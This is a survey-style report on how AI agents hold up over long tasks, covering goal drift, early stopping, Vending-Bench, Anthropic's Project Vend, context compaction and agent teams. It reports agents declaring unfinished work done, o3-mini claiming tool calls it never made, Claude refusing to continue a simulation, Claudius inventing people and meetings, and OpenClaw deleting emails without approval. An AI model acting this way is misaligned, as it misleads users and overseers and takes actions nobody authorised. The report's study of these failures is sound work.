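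As a task gets longer, a model can keep doing one part of each step almost perfectly while getting worse at another. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B, answering without reasoning, on up to 400 records given one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag the record if it had appeared before. In 20 full-length runs the count was never wrong, but mistakes in spotting repeated records were about six times as likely per step in the second half of the run as in the first.

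In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a message before each later record stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model could easily use the correct count when it was given, but didn't check its own count without that help.

The correction formula also assumes that checks miss mistakes at random. In that case, a second check that catches 90% of the remaining mistakes would raise the effective reliability from 0.999 to 0.9999. In practice, two checks often miss the same mistakes. An agent that misunderstands what a customer wants may write the wrong program and then write tests that the wrong program passes. Running those tests again, or asking a copy of the same model to review them, may catch little more. A test written by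 someone who understood the request could catch the mistake on the first run.

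## Why do agents drift, get stuck or stop early when nobody steers them?

A person who works with a model turn by turn decides what to do next, notices failed attempts and says when the work is finished. An agent on its own has to do all this as well as the work itself, and it can fail at managing the work even if it does each step competently. For example, an agent running a shop may write good emails to suppliers but never check whether the goods have arrived.

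Agents of early 2025 often drifted, got stuck or stopped early, sometimes severely. The best models of late 2026 keep a simulated business going for a year, but agents in real shops still plan badly and give in too easily to customers. Training probably explains part of both the weakness and the improvement, though the evidence is mostly indirect.

### Keeping the goal

In goal drift, an agent's actions gradually depart from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a stock trading simulation. The agent manages a fund with a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, it receives money to invest, news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders. The messages contain no direct instruction to change its goal. Every stock fits either the agent's goal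 or a competing one, so its purchases show which goal it is following.

The drift score compares two runs:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \varphi_b - \varphi_e)$$

Here φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent, when not under pressure, puts into stocks that fit its goal, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When four models from 2024 were told only that their goal was profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two most capable models drifted most. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The high scores may therefore partly reflect unclear instructions, since a human fund manager might also listen to stakeholders who want a greener portfolio.

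Agents found it harder to return to a goal after pursuing another one, in this case going back to cutting emissions after a period of maximising profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

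To find the cause, the team replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When the team replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much like the models that made more mistakes after seeing their earlier ones. But an agent that copies random text can't trade at all, which counts as maximum drift, so this test is stronger evidence of imitation than of a change of goal.

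In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the trading task to newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models stuck to their goal for 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, went on drifting. Claude with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. The exact ranking means little because the models all continued the same transcript, but the result suggests that an agent that sticks to its goal in its own work can still drift when it takes over a run that has already drifted.

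### Giving up too soon, or never

Web research is a good test of early stopping because the agent can almost always run another search. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four open-weight models on three sets of difficult questions, with up to 100 turns per question. As runs got longer, the agents increasingly said they couldn't find the answer, or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubts. This happened long before their context windows were full.

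The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each outcome for two of the models. The figures for confident wrong answers come from subtracting the other outcomes' percentages from 100.

| Model | Questions | Right | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | Confident and wrong | No answer before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | BrowseComp | 33.8 | 58.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | BrowseComp | 35.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
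| GLM-4.7 | BrowseComp-Plus | 65.6 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 72.0 | 23.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | xbench-DeepSearch | 56.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | xbench-DeepSearch | 56.2 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

On BrowseComp, these two models made only 22 to 28 tool calls on average before stopping. Models also often gave up when they failed questions that they answered correctly at least four times out of five.

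Xia and colleagues think that agents give up because a record of failed attempts builds up in their context. Among runs of similar length, agents generally gave up more often in those with more unproductive steps. Hard questions could also explain this pattern, since they cause agents both to fail and to give up, but changing the context had a large effect. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching, up to twice per run, lowered its rate of early stopping on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Periodically replacing its context with a summary lowered the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. But 42% of runs now reached the limit without an answer, so most of the searches the agent would have abandoned still failed.

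Other agents keep working without making progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' failures. In one, web agents succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks, but at fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, mainly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. In another, coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had failed.

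### Reporting unfinished work as finished

Chen and colleagues list declaring victory on a half-finished software fix as a mistake that agents make and a junior engineer would not. The confident wrong answers in the search experiment are a related failure that is easier to count. One agent said it had verified every piece of the puzzle and then gave the wrong answer. About a quarter of all runs on xbench-DeepSearch ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was far lower on BrowseComp-Plus, so no single figure describes how often agents do this. Users can do less about this failure than about an agent giving up, because an agent that says it has given up shows them that the work isn't done.

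Agents can also stop before a job is over without claiming anything false. In the ten-day research run by Nijkamp and colleagues, one agent was supposed to watch a training job but ended its turn while the job was still running. The harness added a rule against this to every agent's instructions, but it happened again. The problem ended only after the harness began blocking agents from ending their turn while they had a job running.

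### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Suppose a café owner asks a model for a program that totals the day's orders. In later messages, she adds that cancelled orders don't count and then that staff meals are half price. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper by Philippe Laban and colleagues, compared conversations like this with ones where the user gives all the instructions at once. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces.

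The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but results varied much more from one attempt to the next. Models guessed at details they didn't have yet, wrote a full solution too early, and kept relying on it after new information contradicted it. Agents on long tasks similarly learn many of the requirements only as they work, from files, test results and emails. The experiment used models from early 2025 and earlier, so its 39% figure is probably out of date.

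### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench* at their company, Andon Labs, to test agents on a long job made of easy steps. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers online, order goods by email, set prices, and tell a sub-agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and most runs took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. The model's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save and look up notes.

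The score was the agent's net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But Claude's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. All the models had runs that went wrong, and the models rarely recovered.

The collapses often began with the same small mistake. On the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent assumed in the morning that the goods had already arrived, when they were due later that day. Its instruction to restock the machine therefore failed. Trying again later would have solved the problem, but agents often drew much bigger conclusions from the failure.

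In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It then refused to continue, despite repeated automatic reminders to use its tools. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that it was using a tool without calling it. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and threatened legal action with a one-second deadline. Gemini 2.0 Flash also announced that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

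These collapses didn't closely follow the moment when the 30,000-token memory filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after that point, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory. A growing context therefore can't be the whole explanation, though nine averages are too few to rule out a weaker link. Forgetting may have contributed to the later collapses, because once the memory was full, each new message pushed out an old one.

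Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Agents still start with $500, but suppliers may now try to exploit them, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The average final balances in the table come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

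| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about $5,500 |

GPT-6 Astra almost certainly didn't collapse in any of its five runs the way earlier models did. Andon Labs reports that the runs averaged $15,515, plus or minus $1,074. If one had ended near $500, the other four would have needed to average about $19,300, and the spread would have been several times larger.

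However, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The estimate isn't a measured human result. A coherent agent can also still overpay for stock, so most of the remaining gap may be due to weak business judgment.

### Real shops

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people restocked the shelves. It kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

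Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. One pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

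Its strangest episode lasted from March 31 to April 1. Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal after making up a meeting in which security told it that it was all an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or why it ended.

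Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius now had software to track customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could compare prices in a web browser. Weekly losses largely stopped, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the results don't show how much the newer models contributed.

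Adding a second agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. A separate agent for custom merchandise worked better, possibly because it had a clearly different job.

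Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. The same employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, because it announced that Mihir had won the job. People had to undo this. Anthropic also lent the system to Wall Street Journal journalists. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

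In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents bigger businesses to run. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described a café in Stockholm run by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent hired staff, but it ordered too much, spending $15,000 with suppliers while taking in $9,000. When a customer falsely claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, though it didn't face the unusual demand that followed the opening. A San Francisco store run by a series of Claude models took in $17,194 between March and June, slightly more than the $15,744 it spent on tokens.

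These businesses ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra, and each is a single case. But they suggest that simulations leave out part of the problem, because real customers keep finding new ways to exploit an agent.

### What training may have to do with it

Anthropic suspects that much of Claudius's trouble came from training models to be helpful. A chatbot does well by pleasing the current user, but a shopkeeper who tries to please every customer can lose money. Better prompts reduced Claudius's unwise discounts, so the model could act differently, at least in part. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same eagerness to please in the company's own vending machine agents, none of which made a meaningful profit.

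Short training episodes could have a similar effect. If every training task ends within minutes, the model is never rewarded for actions that only help hours later, such as confirming a delivery or keeping a useful note. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never looked them up. This fits the explanation, as does John Schulman's remark in 2024 that most training had covered single steps, but neither shows that short episodes caused the behaviour.

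On long tasks, rewards are also harder to learn from. Suppose an agent misreads a delivery date at step 40 and its business fails at step 500. If the only reward comes at the end, training discourages all 500 steps about equally, including the 499 good ones, and it takes many runs to isolate the bad step. A pass-or-fail result also carries at most one bit of information, however long the run was. If the agent succeeds only 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. Chen and colleagues found this problem throughout the research they surveyed, and developers often respond by scoring individual steps as well. This arithmetic can't show how much the problem contributes to any particular failure.

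A third suspected cause is that training tasks usually come with a clear assignment, so models rarely have to set their own sub-goals. Agents do seem to lack initiative. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more, and often waited for the next day. Claude, running a radio station, spent the station's income almost as soon as it arrived, with little sign of a long-term plan. Nijkamp and colleagues used a clock to start the agent in charge 211 times, because they didn't expect it to take the initiative itself. But this is only indirect evidence about training, since none of the experiments varied the training tasks.

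The closest thing to such a comparison was accidental. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less on Vending-Bench 2 than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Petersson then learned from Anthropic's documentation that the company had dropped a part of training meant to develop business skills. That would explain the lower score, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

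Developers now train on longer tasks, and newer models are much better at working alone. Testers at the newsletter Latent.Space reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This was an early impression, but it fits the model's steady results on Vending-Bench 2. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from longer training tasks, because the models' reasoning also improved over the same period, and reasoning alone can matter a lot. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal halfway through a run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal with reasoning turned off but usually switched to the new one with it on.

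## How far do summaries, notes and teams of agents make up for a limited context?

An agent can work for days with a context window that holds only a few hours of its work, as long as it saves its progress somewhere it can read later. On tasks whose results stay in files, a plain summary seems to do about as well as more elaborate ways of shortening the context. But summaries often lose instructions about how to do the work. When several agents share a job, they may also all neglect to check the combined result.

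Suppose an agent is changing the price function's output from dollars to cents. It has updated 60 of the 100 files that use the function and filled 900,000 tokens of its million-token context window. About 700,000 of those are old tool results, such as file contents and test output. The owner's instructions take up a few hundred tokens and include leaving the invoicing files alone until she has spoken to her accountant.

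### Summarising and deleting

*Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction, in which the agent pauses while a model summarizes the context, then continues with the summary in place of the old context. In the example, the model might reduce 900,000 tokens to a 5,000-token summary that lists the finished files, the remaining files and a test that still fails. The agent loses the contents of the files it read, but it can open them again. If the summary leaves out the invoicing rule, the agent can't recover it, because the rule existed only in the conversation.

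The timing of compaction also matters. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), if a harness compacts the context only when the window is almost full, the agent works for many steps with outdated and mistaken text. If it compacts at fixed intervals, it may do so in the middle of a subtask and erase details the agent still needs.

A long job needs several compactions, and each summary builds on the last. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces the prompt used by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The prompt gives the model its previous summary and tells it to prune stale or duplicate details. If one summary leaves out a rule, later summaries will usually leave it out too. The harness in *FrogNano* (2026) puts the original task statement next to every new summary, which preserves that statement but doesn't protect instructions that arrive later.

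A simpler technique is to delete old tool results. The harness keeps the agent's commands but replaces each old output with a short placeholder. This could free most of the 700,000 tokens without changing the owner's instructions, though the agent loses anything it noticed in a file and didn't write down.

Researchers disagree about how much compaction hurts performance. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs that had succeeded, compacted them partway through, and tested whether an agent could still finish. Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, finished 68.5% of the time, and the average across all twelve was 56.7%. Some of these runs might have failed on a second attempt even with the full context, so compaction probably caused only part of the shortfall.

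In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that compaction did little harm to newer models. They used the same harness throughout and gave agents long tasks such as reproducing machine learning papers and rebuilding existing programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no measurable difference in performance between compaction at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on paper reproduction when compaction happened early and about 0.60 when it happened later.

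None of the four alternatives tested beat a plain summary by the model itself. Saving the full history to a file didn't help, and neither did deleting old tool results before summarizing. Having a smaller model write the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on paper reproduction by 16 points but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's. The tests used only three papers and ran each setting twice per task, so they could have missed modest effects.

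Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks suit compaction unusually well, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress stays on disk. They cite an earlier experiment in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test but 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on almost every line of the input.

Developers can also train models to write better summaries, but *RECAP* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end of a long task is weak evidence of whether any one summary was good.

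### Which instructions get lost

The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything other than its own implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt called for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The omissions don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating started before the first summary.

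Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these constraints. They lost 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, like the invoicing rule.

Omitting a rule from a summary can cause damage. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open-weight model. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary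 had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, 13 sessions still had unauthorised deletions, so keeping a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys it.

In a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept only 17% of the constraints they had inserted into long histories, compared with 81% in the coding sessions. Most of the models writing the summaries were small, and the inserted constraints were often unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes them easier to overlook. Users of good coding agents probably see a rate closer to 81%, but that still means losing about one constraint in five in a single compaction.

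The same team found a remedy that takes little compute. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any constraints to a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

### Keeping the record outside the window

An agent can also keep notes in files. In the example, it might write that prices are now in cents, which 60 files it has changed, and that invoicing is off limits. Whenever its context is cut, it rereads the notes, but it loses anything it didn't write down. Notes are also useless if the agent never opens them, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's daily summaries in the vending machine simulation.

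With retrieval, the harness saves every event in full and searches this record for relevant passages before each step. The agent sees only what the search finds. For example, if an earlier remark about an accountant matters when the agent is about to open a file called tax_totals, the search has to connect the remark with the file name.

Recursive Language Models, which Salle and colleagues describe, keep the input outside the context as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the input or split it into pieces, and it can call itself on each piece, so mostly results enter its context. The agent in the example could retrieve and reread every message the owner ever sent, but it would still miss any passage that its code didn't select. In the experiments Salle and colleagues cite, this method beat the GPT-5 agent that used compaction.

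Zeng and colleagues compared several of these techniques on LOCA-bench, where agents gather information from sources such as emails and course pages. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded when agents had 128,000 tokens of material to explore. Calling tools through code works somewhat like a Recursive Language Model. The agent writes a program that, for example, fetches every page of a product catalogue, and only the program's final output enters the context.

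| Technique | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Deleting old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Telling the model how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Calling tools through code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

A single run changes a score by 1.3 points, so many of the differences are noise. Code is the only technique that clearly helped all three models, and it also shortened their runs. The comparison is unfair to compaction and deletion, because for Gemini and GPT-5.2 these started only at 200,000 tokens. Without any technique, Gemini's runs averaged 101,000 tokens and GPT-5.2's averaged 141,000, so in many runs compaction and deletion probably never started.

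The best evidence on retrieval comes from *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2026). The paper's system stores each observation with a record of the action that produced it and links related observations in a graph. Before each step, it searches using both the original task and the latest event, then shows the agent at most 5,000 tokens of evidence, grouped by the requirement it relates to.

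A store of past events can help an agent, but the benefit depends on the model and the task. With GPT-5.6-luna, it raised average success on three benchmarks from 44.5% with a plain loop of reasoning and acting to 50.2%. Most of the gain came from web research, where success rose from 62.4% to 73.5%. Success on software fixes rose from 60.3% to 64.7%, but this took about twice as many model calls. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average rose from 43.8% to 45.9%, but success on web research fell from 68.2% to 62.7%.

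### Ten days on one job

Nijkamp and colleagues combined most of these techniques in their ten-day run. The agent had to reproduce the finding that reinforcement learning collapses if a model trains on examples from too old a version of itself, and that a mathematical correction prevents this.

In each of the run's 211 cycles, the lead agent read a short status file, the plan and the human's past decisions, then chose what to do next. The harness prevented it from finishing until it had updated the status file. To save space in its context, the lead agent never read more than forty lines of any log. It delegated longer reading and most of the work to other agents, in 438 sessions. Each session had a written brief that listed the goal, the files to read and what to report back.

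Worker agents sometimes needed more than a brief. Three worker sessions failed to speed up a training step that took 958 seconds. The lead agent then listed six possible causes of the slowness in order of likelihood and sent a worker new directions every half hour, which brought the step down to 180 seconds within one session.

The lead agent also requested 30 reviews from agents that hadn't seen the earlier conversation, which produced seven critical findings. One reviewer noticed that a model could pass a planned test without solving the task, so the lead agent rebuilt the test before using it.

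The agent referred 25 matters to the person overseeing it, or two to three a day, so it still had some supervision, though far less than a chatbot needs. The team didn't repeat the run with parts of the harness removed, so we can't tell whether the notes, the reviews or the person's answers mattered most.

### What teams add and what they cost

Sub-agents let a job use more context than one window can hold. The agent in the price example could assign ten of the remaining 40 files to each of four sub-agents. Each would start with only its brief in context and send back a paragraph, so the main agent's context would grow by a few hundred tokens instead of hundreds of thousands. The four could also work at the same time. But a sub-agent can't follow the invoicing rule if the main agent leaves it out of the brief.

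Sub-agents may not help if the main agent delegates badly. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.0% of runs with a simple harness and 26.7% with Anthropic's own agent harness, which offers sub-agents. The difference could be due to chance, but the records show a plausible cause. Claude launched many sub-agents to collect quizzes and assignments without giving them the tools to do it. It then had to do the work itself with less context left, and eventually made up some of the details.

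Teams can also neglect problems that a single agent would fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if missed. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the builders had to decide which goal mattered more. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

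The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves when it works alone, or even in one team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

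Transcripts suggest that the sepsis teams did worse because each programmer worked on one part, and the teams less often tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix the problem. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the recommender task.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a document on what safety required. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. The study shows that a team needs a person or agent whose job is to check the work as a whole. It tested only Claude models, and it measured which goal the agents favoured, so it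 doesn't show that teams are worse at building software.

### Can notes replace learning?

Human employees get better at a job by doing it, but a model's weights don't change after training. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued in a blog post that this lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck that developers wouldn't remove within a few years. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

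One possible way for a model to learn on the job is to keep its experience in context instead of changing its weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case for this before arguing against it. People often say that new employees take six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into a model's context, the model could use it at every step and wouldn't need to change its weights.

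Patel's main objection is that the stored context would keep growing with every user and every month. Epoch AI estimates that several months of text and sound alone would fill about 40 of today's context windows. Notes would be much shorter, but they would leave out most of the experience. Patel also argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations. What a model learns in one context also doesn't reach its other users unless it gets back into the weights.

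Changing a model's weights through new training tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A file of notes doesn't have this problem, and a person can read and correct it.

The ten-day run supports the case for notes up to a point. The agent's early findings changed how it worked later, for example when a recipe that a stronger model had found went into the briefs for cheaper ones. Nijkamp and colleagues propose this as the standard that any method of updating weights has to beat, though they don't call it learning. But a ten-day project with measurable results doesn't test whether notes can capture knowledge that is much harder to write down than a recipe, such as how a good video editor knows when to cut.

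In late November 2026, Patel was still arguing that missing learning abilities make models less productive (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He said GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, so AI could become very good at it without first learning on the job as people do. AI could then help develop the abilities it lacks.

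### Is the harness now the limit?

Nijkamp and colleagues argue that the ability to work for days comes from the harness rather than the model. Chen and colleagues also often see the harness as the limiting factor, but they list how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

On LOCA-bench, each model's best technique raised its score by between 11 and 15 points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose from 34.0% to 49.3% with Anthropic's version of calling tools through code. The choice of model mattered more, since DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 24.0% with its best technique, while GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% with none.

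More elaborate harnesses can also make results worse. Wang, Peng and Wang tested four harnesses besides their own, and with GPT-5.6-luna all four did worse on average than the plain loop, which scored 44.5%. The best scored 22.7% and the worst 4.9%. On software fixes, one used about eight times as many tokens as the plain loop and succeeded about a third as often. The researchers set up these four harnesses themselves, so poor configuration may explain some of the low scores, but extra machinery clearly doesn't help automatically.

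Newer models also seem to depend less on the details of the harness. GPT-5.4 did as well after 16 or more compactions as after a few, while GPT-5.3-Codex got worse after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries or may have had more training in continuing from them. Either way, the model now does some of the work that a careful harness used to do.

The claim that the harness is now the main limit is therefore too strong for most tasks that researchers have measured. It is more convincing for jobs that involve many times more text than the context window can hold, because even with a very good model, an agent can't continue after its context is cut unless the harness gives it a summary, a file or some other record of its work.

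## How much extended work do agents complete inside real organisations?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best agent tested on freelance projects matched the professional's work on fewer than one in six. Both rates had at least doubled within a year. Evidence like this is closer to ordinary work than METR's tests are, but harder to interpret, because companies rarely time people on the same tasks and staff choose which tasks to give to agents.

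### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's first account, published on September 6, 2026, covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents in their normal work from January to July. (OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.) An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may have raised the success rates because agents tend to do better on tasks with a clear outcome.

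Success rates generally rose, but over the previous six months, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In its second account, from November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. It had changed its method, so these figures don't continue the September series.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
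|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. But their success depended heavily on the kind of work. Two figures in the next table, for technical questions and for building environments, come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

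| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run may take a person hours, but much of that time goes into repeating the same checks. Code for running models has to fit into a large existing system, and an agent can easily break something it hasn't read. Success rates varied less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

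OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and code for running models (25% success). If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any change in the agents. Changes in delegation can also make improvement look smaller than it is, because researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems.

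An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful, because a researcher can throw away the failed attempts. At peak times, two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer helped by a model from 2024. But someone has to find out which attempts failed, and TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

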